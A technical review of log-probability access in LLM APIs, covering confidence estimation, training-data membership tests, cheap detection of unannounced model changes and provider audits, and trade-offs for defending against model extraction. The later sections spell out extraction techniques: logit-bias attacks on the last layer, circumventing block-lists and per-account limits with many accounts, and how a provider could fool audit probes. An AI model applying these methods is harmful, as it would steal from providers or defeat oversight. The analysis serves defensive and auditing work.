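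To score a text that the user supplies, the API has to return a log-probability for each of its tokens. OpenAI's API stopped doing this in 2023, so the CompMath researchers graded closed models on the answers the models wrote. Scoring an ordinary text in the same way shows how well a model predicts it. Scoring also takes little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one pass through the model to score a given text, K passes to score K options, and one pass per token to write an answer.

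For grading multiple-choice questions, the model's written answer is often enough, and it can be more reliable than the first token's probabilities. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways those probabilities can mislead. The model may begin with "I believe the answer is", so that no answer letter is likely as the first token, or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary word rather than as its choice.

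Grading a model's written answers adds sampling noise to its score. If a model picks the right option with probability 0.7 on each of 500 multiple-choice questions, grading one sampled answer per question gives a score with a standard error of about two percentage points from sampling alone. The log-probabilities give the expected score of 70% directly.

### Confidence and abstention

A company that automates decisions with a language model may want to act on the answers that are probably right and send the rest to a person, which requires a confidence score for each answer. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right. They discriminate well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, so random scores give 0.5. A user can correct poor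 calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this doesn't improve discrimination because the order of the scores stays the same.

The simplest confidence score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which requires one number per token. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared this average with several alternatives on 10,705 answers from a model with 2 billion parameters, almost all to reading-comprehension questions. The average reached an AUROC of 0.80. Separate classifiers that read only the question, passage and answer did equally well, but they needed thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. Asking the model to state its confidence was barely better than guessing. A classifier that read the model's hidden vector, which APIs don't return, reached about 0.88.

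The average worked only when it was taken over the tokens of the answer itself. When it included the surrounding formatting and explanation, the AUROC fell to 0.64. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the log-probabilities, with an average error of 0.07 against 0.11. But good calibration doesn't make a score useful, since giving every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

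Log-probabilities did less well in Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, which used Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. In the table, the third column is the average accuracy on the accepted answers as the share of rejected answers rises from none to all:

| Confidence score | AUROC | Accuracy averaged over rejection rates | Relative cost |
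|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.573 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

The main problem with stated confidence was that the model used so few values. On a set of film-review sentences, it gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

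The last row of the table fixes this by using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number:

confidence = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the units digit. Averaging over these probabilities gives a confidence of 87 + 4 = 91. With these finer scores, the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The method needs up to ten probabilities at each of the two digit positions, so a top-20 list should normally include them.

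Fine distinctions between scores matter most when false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested safety filters at a threshold that wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless texts. They supplied the model's reply up to the label, then compared the probabilities that "Safe" or "Unsafe" would come next. These two usually add up to nearly 1, so one of them would be enough. With reasoning switched off, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0% using the confidence it stated in its reply. On five of the nine data sets, stated confidence caught no unsafe texts. The two scores ranked the texts similarly overall, so stated confidence probably did worse because its values are coarser.

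With reasoning switched on, the figures were 16.8% and 15.5%, so most of the advantage disappeared. As the model reasoned, its label probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. For one harmless prompt, a smaller model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during its reasoning. The case for log-probabilities is therefore weaker for models that reason before they answer, unless the user can turn the reasoning off.

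A related score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reads it from a list of the top 20 log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, a user can estimate confidence by sampling several answers and counting how often they agree. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) objects that this method would give the answer "3" to "1 + 1" a confidence of 0.8 if it appeared in eight of ten samples. The objection is correct, but it also applies to token probabilities, because the sample frequencies estimate them.

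*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities reached different conclusions, and that which method does better can depend on how they are measured, even for the same answers.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models were trained. A base model, trained only to predict text, usually has well-calibrated next-token probabilities. According to the research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the post-training that turns it into an assistant makes calibration significantly worse. One explanation is that training on human preferences shifts probability towards a favoured answer and away from others that may also be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can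 get worse even as accuracy improves.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answers during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. When nearly every answer scores close to 1, the differences between scores are small, and rounding would erase many of them.

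The damage to calibration isn't always permanent. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in a Qwen3 model that had been through reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) argues that post-training changes where in the reasoning the confidence is reliable. After reinforcement learning, confidence early in the reasoning was a weak signal of whether the answer was right, but confidence over the whole reasoning clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. In a Qwen model trained by on-policy distillation, wrong reasoning could get higher confidence than right reasoning.

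A customer therefore can't take an assistant's token probabilities at face value. They are still useful to someone who has a few hundred checked answers to choose a threshold from.

### Tests for memorised training data

Authors and researchers sometimes want to know whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most tests start from the model's loss on the text, the average of −ln p over its tokens, because a model tends to predict text it has seen before unusually well. Some texts are easy for any model, so the tests correct for that. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that subtracts the loss of a reference model:

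f(x) = L(x; target) − L(x; reference)

One test for whether a model was trained on a text subtracts a reference model's loss on the text from the target model's loss. If the target's loss is 1.9 and the reference model's is 2.6, the difference is −0.7, which suggests that the target was trained on the text. Another test divides the target's loss by the text's compressed size. Both tests require a log-probability for every token of the supplied text, and even with that data it is difficult to detect whether the text was used in training.

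Membership inference tests seem to lose surprisingly little accuracy without log-probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) looks for the tested text's word sequences in the model's output. This method matched or beat the best tests with access to the model's internals, although newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) also works from sampled text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates each word's probability from sampled continuations, and on open models it matched or beat many tests that use log-probabilities.

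On commercial models, that method detected an average of 42% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. If 100 out of 1,000 texts were in the training data, it would flag 42 of them along with 45 that weren't. This is good enough to compare collections of texts but not to prove that a model saw a particular article. The text-only tests also need many queries to be accurate, because they estimate probabilities by sampling.

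### Detecting an unannounced change

Customers who choose a fixed version of a model expect it to stay the same, but a provider may retrain it, change a hidden prompt, or quantise it (store the weights at lower precision to save money). Changes can also be accidental. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

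Log-probabilities make such changes very cheap to detect. The test designed by Chauvin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with its top-k log-probabilities. Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log-probability in that list, since its real value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability over each period. The test statistic S is the absolute difference between the two averages, averaged over all the tokens.
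4. Pool the 2N answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed S.

Suppose two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40 and −1.60 in the first period, and −0.46 and −1.50 in the second. Then S = (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. A single comparison wouldn't be enough, because identical requests often return slightly different log-probabilities. Almost any prompt will do, since fine-tuning and quantisation affect almost all the weights and so almost every output.

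Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models in 58 ways each and compared their test with two that use only text. Here AUROC measures how well a test separates altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost is for sending each test's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
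| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test's clearest advantage is its cost, roughly a thousandth of the cheaper alternative's, since the confidence intervals of the top two AUROC figures overlap. It was also much more sensitive to small changes, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. All three tests had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA moved a model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

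The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. They couldn't verify these results. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers they contacted, wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

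The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. A provider could also defeat the test by recognising the prompt and returning stored answers, though it might be embarrassed if anyone noticed. Limits on requests are another obstacle. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began requiring at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted one.

### The same test from text alone

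A year ago, log-probabilities had no close substitute for this purpose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one that uses only the returned token. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost exactly equally likely to come next.

If two tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time, but at a very low temperature a tiny change in the model makes one appear far more often than the other. Raising one logit by 0.01 changes that token's share to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap becomes 0.01/0.001 = 10, and the token appears more than 99.99% of the time. If one token is clearly ahead from the start, a small change has no visible effect at low temperature.

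The auditor finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that return different tokens. The auditor then monitors the model by sampling each of five prompts three times. In tests on nine open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. No earlier text-only test reached 0.9 overall, and the closest cost $67.

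Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes hourly monitoring about 15 times as expensive, though still very cheap. The loss of coverage is greater, since the researchers found border inputs on just 78% of 131 endpoints, and had to pay for extra reasoning tokens to find some of them. The method can't work if the API hides the reasoning, because the auditor never sees the first token.

In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

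### Checking that a provider serves the advertised model

Monitoring compares an API only with its own past, so it can't detect that a provider has served a cheaper model from the beginning. For open-weight models, the auditor can instead compare the API with a copy running on their own computer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights.

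If the API returned log-probabilities, an auditor with a copy of the claimed model could compare them directly with the copy's, allowing for small differences between machines. With only text, the auditor can still use the copy to judge the API's replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the API's replies are equally likely to fall at any rank among the claimed model's own replies, as they should be if both come from the same model. The paper tests this method on quantised, fine-tuned and completely replaced models.

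A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore scores each reply separately. A reply's surprisal is minus its total log-probability under the claimed model. If that model's own replies have an average surprisal of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, a reply with a surprisal of 150 scores 3. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, so the test looks for replies that remain unusual at every temperature.

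One test for model substitution raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The API doesn't have to return any numbers, but someone has to calculate the log-probabilities. For a closed model, only the provider can do this, so outsiders have no independent reference.

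### The argument over researcher access

Researchers who evaluate models for dangerous abilities usually have no more access than a paying customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current third-party evaluations as black-box, meaning the evaluator sends queries and sees outputs. Bucknall and Trager argued for deeper, structured access in 2023, and Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

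*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places log-probabilities in grey-box access, an intermediate level that also includes logits, internal activations and the ability to fine-tune. Its main argument for log-probabilities is that they let evaluators calculate how often a model would do something, which is more accurate than estimating it from samples. This matters most for rare behaviour. If a model starts a harmful reply once in a million attempts, a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, but evaluators can calculate how likely it is from the log-probability of that opening. Grey-box access also lets evaluators test a model's safeguards with additional automated attack methods.

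The argument against providing log-probabilities is that they also help people extract a model's last layer, recover hidden prompts or distil the model. A provider can't tell from a single request whether it comes from an auditor or a competitor.

These risks vary by model. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, asks providers to return log-probabilities especially for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where he sees no threat from model stealing. He is clearly right about open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. His argument is weaker for closed models behind the frontier, since they can still be worth copying. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) suggests giving evaluators access through isolated environments or encrypted APIs, which would avoid releasing log-probabilities to every customer.

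### The least output each use needs

In the table, a top-1 score is the log-probability of the token the API returns. A chosen token is one the user names or supplies, whether or not the model would have written it.

| Use | Least output | Result with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grading multiple-choice answers | Label | Works, with some sampling noise |
| Checking an open-weight model against its published weights | Label or text | Works if the auditor runs a copy |
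| Estimating confidence and detecting errors | Top-1 score for each token of the answer | Stated confidence ranged from near chance to slightly better than token probabilities |
| Setting a threshold between two labels | Top-1 score | 10.0% of unsafe texts caught instead of 30.6%, or 15.5% instead of 16.8% with reasoning |
| Comparing the probabilities of lettered options | Top-k, long enough to include every letter | Requires repeated sampling |
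| Refining a stated confidence with digit probabilities | Top-k at two positions | Only a few distinct values |
| Detecting an unannounced change | Top-k at one position | About 15 times the cost, on 78% of endpoints |
| Asking whether an answer is true (P(True)) | Score of a chosen token | Stated confidence or repeated sampling |
| Scoring options as text, or any given text | Score of a chosen token at every position | Generated answers for options; costly sampling for other texts |
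| Testing for memorised training data | Score of a chosen token at every position | Similar accuracy in several tests, with many more queries |
| Matching an output to a model's last layer | Full distribution | Not possible from ordinary replies |

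## Choosing how much output an API returns

OpenAI and xAI have stopped returning log-probabilities for their newest reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Some of their other models still return log-probabilities. DeepSeek's models do too, as do Google's, though less reliably.

### What providers returned in late 2026

OpenAI's chat completions API can return up to 20 log-probabilities per output token and accepts a logit bias from −100 to 100, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*, but support differs between models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probabilities setting from requests to any GPT-6 model whose reasoning is on. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but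 not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

xAI's *Chat Completions* limits log-probabilities to models older than Grok 4.20. Newer models ignore the setting without returning an error, so a program may not notice that the scores are missing. In 2025, all the xAI models that Chauvin and colleagues tested still returned them.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support* (rodrigomalara) gives the limit as 20 tokens. Access also depends on the interface. A reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* said that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't support log-probabilities, and a developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface omits them too.

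| Provider and models | Log-probabilities per token | Tokens covered | Logit bias | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | None | Varies by model | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | Up to 20 | Output only | Varies by model | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o (no reasoning) | Up to 20 | Output only | −100 to 100 | October 2026 |
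| Google: Gemini on Vertex AI | Up to 20 | Output only | No such setting | 2025 |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 and newer | None | None | Not supported | October 2026 |
| xAI: older Grok models | Up to 8 | Output only | Not supported | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek: deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro | Up to 20 | Output, including reasoning | No such setting | November 2026 |

Anthropic's Claude returns only text, according to *SODA*.

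An API can return log-probabilities for a reasoning model, but some don't. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a field for the log-probabilities of the reasoning text as well as those of the answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that GPT-5.1 returned some log-probabilities while other models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series rejected the request. In 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models.

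None of these APIs scores prompt text. But DeepSeek has a beta feature that lets users supply the start of a reply, so an extractor could still score a student model's text one token at a time.

### Returning fewer or coarser scores

Returning only labels prevents someone from solving equations for a classifier's weights or using scores to identify a decision tree's leaves. It does much less to stop someone with suitable images from training a copy on the labels. Users who need only the top class are unaffected, but others can no longer set their own confidence threshold for sending doubtful cases to a person. For a language model, the equivalent is returning only text, which still allows distillation.

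Capping the number of token scores an API returns matters most when users can apply a logit bias to move hidden tokens into the list. Carlini and colleagues describe a reference-token method that takes 1/(k − 1) queries per logit when the list shows k tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 5,300 queries when the list shows 20 tokens, 25,000 when it shows 5, and 100,000 when it shows 2. If the API ignores the logit bias when it makes the list, this method fails at every list length. A short list can also leave out answer letters and digits that honest users need.

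Rounding outputs to modest precision stops exact attacks on small networks, but it would do less to protect a language model's last layer. If log-probabilities are rounded to two decimals, the difference between any two has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.004. That is less than half the noise of 0.01 in the earlier example, so it would hide only the weakest directions in the logits. Users would also lose small differences between confident answers, which can be the only differences between those answers after reinforcement learning.

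### Restricting the logit bias

Removing the logit bias prevents both the reference-token method and the search that uses only returned tokens. Carlini and colleagues point out that the logit bias also has legitimate uses, such as restricting a model's answers or imitating fine-tuning. Some users no longer need it to restrict answers, because OpenAI's structured outputs can make a reply match a format the developer specifies.

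A less restrictive option is to let each request use either a logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper with both. However, attackers can still use the token-only search under this ban. The ban also stops users from restricting a model to four answer letters and reading the letters' probabilities in the same request.

Since March 2024, OpenAI has let users combine logit bias with log-probabilities, but the bias no longer changes the list of top log-probabilities. An API that does this must also hide the log-probability of any unlikely token that a user forces. Otherwise, an extractor could give each token in turn a bias of 100 and read its original log-probability in the reply, at one query per token. DeepSeek doesn't offer a logit bias, but even if it did, this method would fail because DeepSeek returns −9999 for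 any token outside the top 20. Google Cloud may return the log-probability of a chosen token outside its top list, but it has no bias setting that would let users force one.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest a block-list, which lets users ban tokens but not promote them. They expect this to prevent their attack, but whether it does depends on when the API calculates the log-probabilities. Suppose the API calculates them after applying the ban and returns the top two. If the extractor bans "dog" in the earlier example, the API returns −0.027 for fox and −3.627 for cat. These differ by 3.6, the same as their original logits.

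If the API shows the top five tokens, the extractor can keep the first as a reference, ban the other four and read the next four. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, as many as with the bias. To prevent this, the provider can return log-probabilities calculated before the ban or limit the block-list to a few hundred tokens. Users could still exclude words but could no longer make a word slightly more or less likely.

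### Limits per prompt, and extra accounts

Extracting the last layer requires more logits for each prompt than the hidden dimension, so a provider could limit how many logits a user can collect for each one. To hide dimensions up to 4,096 when each query returns five log-probabilities, Carlini and colleagues would allow 819 (4,096/5) logit-bias queries per prompt. Few honest users would send the same prompt that many times with different biases. The provider must choose the limit without using the model's real dimension, or the limit would reveal it.

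If the limit applies to each account separately, two accounts are enough to defeat it. Each can measure 4 × 819 = 3,276 logits with the reference-token method, for a total of 6,552. With 31 accounts, an extractor can collect all 100,000 logits, then reuse the same accounts for the next prompt. To prevent this, the provider would have to count queries across all customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that this means keeping a record of everyone's queries, which creates privacy risks. A common prompt could also reach the limit even if no one is attempting extraction.

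Daily limits have the same weakness. If an extraction takes Q requests and each account can send L requests a day, finishing in D days takes Q / (L × D) accounts. The token-only search for a last layer takes about 1.5 billion requests. With a limit of 10,000 requests a day, 5,000 accounts could finish it in 30 days. Anthropic has reported a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Distillation is even harder to limit this way. The campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and a business could easily send more than that in normal use. *DistillGuard* notes that an API can't distinguish the kind of distillation query used in the paper from a legitimate one. Carlini and colleagues consider detecting suspicious patterns across queries, but warn that such detectors are often easy to evade.

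OpenAI and xAI let business customers tag requests with a stable identifier for each of their own users. This helps trace abuse that comes through an honest business, but a reseller that helps extractors can invent the identifiers.

### Extra charges and verified access

A provider could charge more for log-probabilities or limit how often each customer can request them. A user of an earlier Gemini model reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that three calls exhausted the daily allowance. Even hourly monitoring would need at least 24 calls a day.

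An extra charge protects a model only until another extraction method becomes cheaper. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, charging an extra 0.007 cents per query would raise the cost of extraction with log-probabilities from $512 to about $7,600, the cost of the token-only search. A higher charge would cost honest users more without adding protection, unless the provider also removed the logit bias.

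Verified access gives detailed outputs only to approved users. OpenAI already restricts access to specialised models this way. Its Daybreak programme has two levels of access for cybersecurity work, with separate approval for the more powerful tools. Organisations must also apply to use GPT-6 Rosalind for life-sciences research. A provider could offer log-probabilities the same way, under a contract that bans distillation and lets the provider withdraw access.

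Requiring approval stops anonymous extractors but not an approved organisation that breaks its contract or loses control of its account. Small research groups may not have the time or institutional backing to apply. The provider would also choose its own auditors and know which requests came from them. An auditor who wants to detect an unannounced change to the model needs to look like an ordinary customer, because the provider could serve approved accounts a different version.

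### Changing the last layer

The provider can also redesign the model so that its logits no longer lie in an h-dimensional subspace. Carlini and colleagues suggest using two final layers with a non-linear function between them and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. Users would still get complete log-probabilities, but the model would take much more computation to run. With h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an ordinary last layer has about 410 million weights, while the second new layer alone would have more than 10 billion.

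Adding false dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small, is much cheaper but only disguises the model's width. Storing the weights at low precision might even help an extractor, because in principle only one version of the extracted matrix would match the provider's coarse values, which would remove the remaining uncertainty. Finding that version is NP-hard in general, but Carlini and colleagues don't know whether it is hard for real models.

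### A decision for a photograph classifier

Suppose a company sells a classifier for ten kinds of photograph, like the CIFAR-10 model with 93.9% accuracy. It wants to protect the classifier's capability, so that copying the model isn't much cheaper than building a rival. Shafran and colleagues estimate the cost of a training set as

n × (price per label + cost of finding an image)

Copying makes sense if this cost is lower for the extractor than for someone starting from scratch. For CIFAR-10, they assume the 60,000 photographs are free, which leaves up to $2,400 for labels. The table uses Shi and colleagues' results for extractors with generated images and 2018 prices of $1 to $10 per thousand queries. Training costs aren't included.

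| | All probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for a copy with about 88% accuracy | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $5 to $50 | $200 to $2,000 |
| Price per query at which they cost $2,400 | 48 cents | 1.2 cents |

If these figures are right, withholding the probabilities makes the copy 40 times as expensive. At the top price of one cent per query, copying without them costs almost as much as labelling a new training set, and the copy is about six points less accurate than the original. But if Shi and colleagues' other figure for 5,000 label queries (87%) is correct, a copy nearly as accurate as the original costs at most $50, and withholding the probabilities achieves very little.

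The protection is also weaker when the extractor has real photographs. Shafran and colleagues give the example of an extractor with 3,000 photographs from the original training set, who would break even at 80 cents per label. At the 2018 prices, labelling them through the API costs between $3 and $30 in total, or 0.1 to 1 cent per label.

An app that sorts holiday photographs needs only the label. A company that sends doubtful photographs to a person also needs to know how confident the model is, and the provider could give it a label with one of three confidence levels. With ten labels, this allows 30 possible answers, so each answer carries at most 4.9 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a label alone. Users could set aside doubtful cases but could not set their own thresholds.

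For this classifier, that is a sensible default, with full probabilities for customers under contract. The balance would change if a specialist had to label the images at $5 each. A rival would then have to spend $300,000 on labels, and even label-only extraction would be much cheaper. The provider would need to charge much more per query or keep strict control over customers, but users making specialist decisions would probably need the scores more. OpenAI returns scores from its own moderation classifier, and in June 2026 it made them available alongside generated text.

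### A decision for a language model

Now take a model with 7 billion parameters, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000. Suppose it costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6 Sol. A short query with eight input tokens and one output token costs $0.000026. The table compares an API where the bias can change a list of five log-probabilities with one that returns only tokens but still accepts a bias:

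| What the provider wants to protect | With log-probabilities | With tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the hidden dimension | $110 | $1,600 |
| Weights: the last layer | $2,700 | $39,000 |

At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $10 and $50 per million tokens, every figure would be five times as high.

Building a rival model would cost roughly $146,000. This estimate assumes 2 trillion training tokens, six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and processors that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2.50 an hour. It covers only the final training run, not staff, data or failed attempts.

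Even $39,000 is well below that, but the last layer contains only about 6% of the weights and is no substitute for a rival model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. The hidden dimension could be more useful to a competitor, who would probably pay $1,600 for it as readily as $110.

Removing the logit bias protects a model's weights and architecture better than removing the log-probabilities. Without a bias, the API returns only 20 log-probabilities per token, far fewer than the 4,096 logits needed for each prompt, and no known method recovers the last layer from such lists. A provider mainly concerned about weights or architecture can therefore keep returning the top 20 log-probabilities.

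Protecting capability is a different problem. An extractor who collects 200,000 replies of 1,000 tokens, with 100-token prompts, pays $2,040 for text alone. If log-probabilities made a tenth as many replies enough, the bill would fall to $204, though nobody has measured such a large saving. Withholding the log-probabilities would then add $1,836 to the bill, just over 1% of the estimated cost of a rival. Jiang puts the price of distillation at only tens of dollars for a few thousand queries.

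To weigh a defence against its effect on users, Jiang compares two ratios:

student's retained performance = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

users' loss = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

In Jiang's mathematics test, when 15% of the teacher's answers were made wrong, the student kept 97% of its performance and users lost 13% of theirs. In the school mathematics test by Fang and colleagues, a student trained without logits kept 94% of the accuracy it had with them. Withholding log-probabilities doesn't affect a user who only reads the text, but the safety filter lost 67% of its detection rate, which fell from 30.6% to 10.0%. With reasoning on, the loss was 8%. These results come from different models and tasks, but they show how unevenly the losses can be distributed.

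For this model, the best default is to return the top 20 log-probabilities for generated tokens and offer no logit bias. Scores for text that users supply are more useful for on-policy distillation, so the provider could reserve them for approved researchers. Ordinary customers would then have no cheap way to score a given text.

### Cheap protection or a burden on honest users

Providers have the most reason to withhold all scores when few customers use them. They give up little and make hidden prompts harder to recover. They also don't have to predict future attacks, which matters because they can't take back outputs an extractor has already collected. Carlini and colleagues note that two seemingly harmless settings made their attack possible, and they invite other researchers to extend it beyond one layer. Sokhansanj's argument about trade secrets gives providers another reason to withhold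 detailed outputs.

The argument against limiting output detail is that extractors can still use the text, while honest users often have no equally good alternative to the missing information. Shafran and colleagues think the practical threat from copying classifiers is often exaggerated, because extractors who need data and labels face costs similar to the original developer's. Unreliable access also causes problems for developers. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer describes trying for almost a year to use Google's log-probabilities, which repeatedly appeared and disappeared.

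Measuring how many fewer replies a distiller needs with top-20 log-probabilities, using a current model and the same training budget, would narrow the disagreement over whether to return them. If the reduction is small, withholding log-probabilities mostly harms users. If it is very large, a provider could reasonably restrict them even after removing the logit bias parameter. Neither OpenAI's nor xAI's developer documentation gives extraction as the reason for removing log-probabilities, so their decisions aren't evidence of how large the reduction is.
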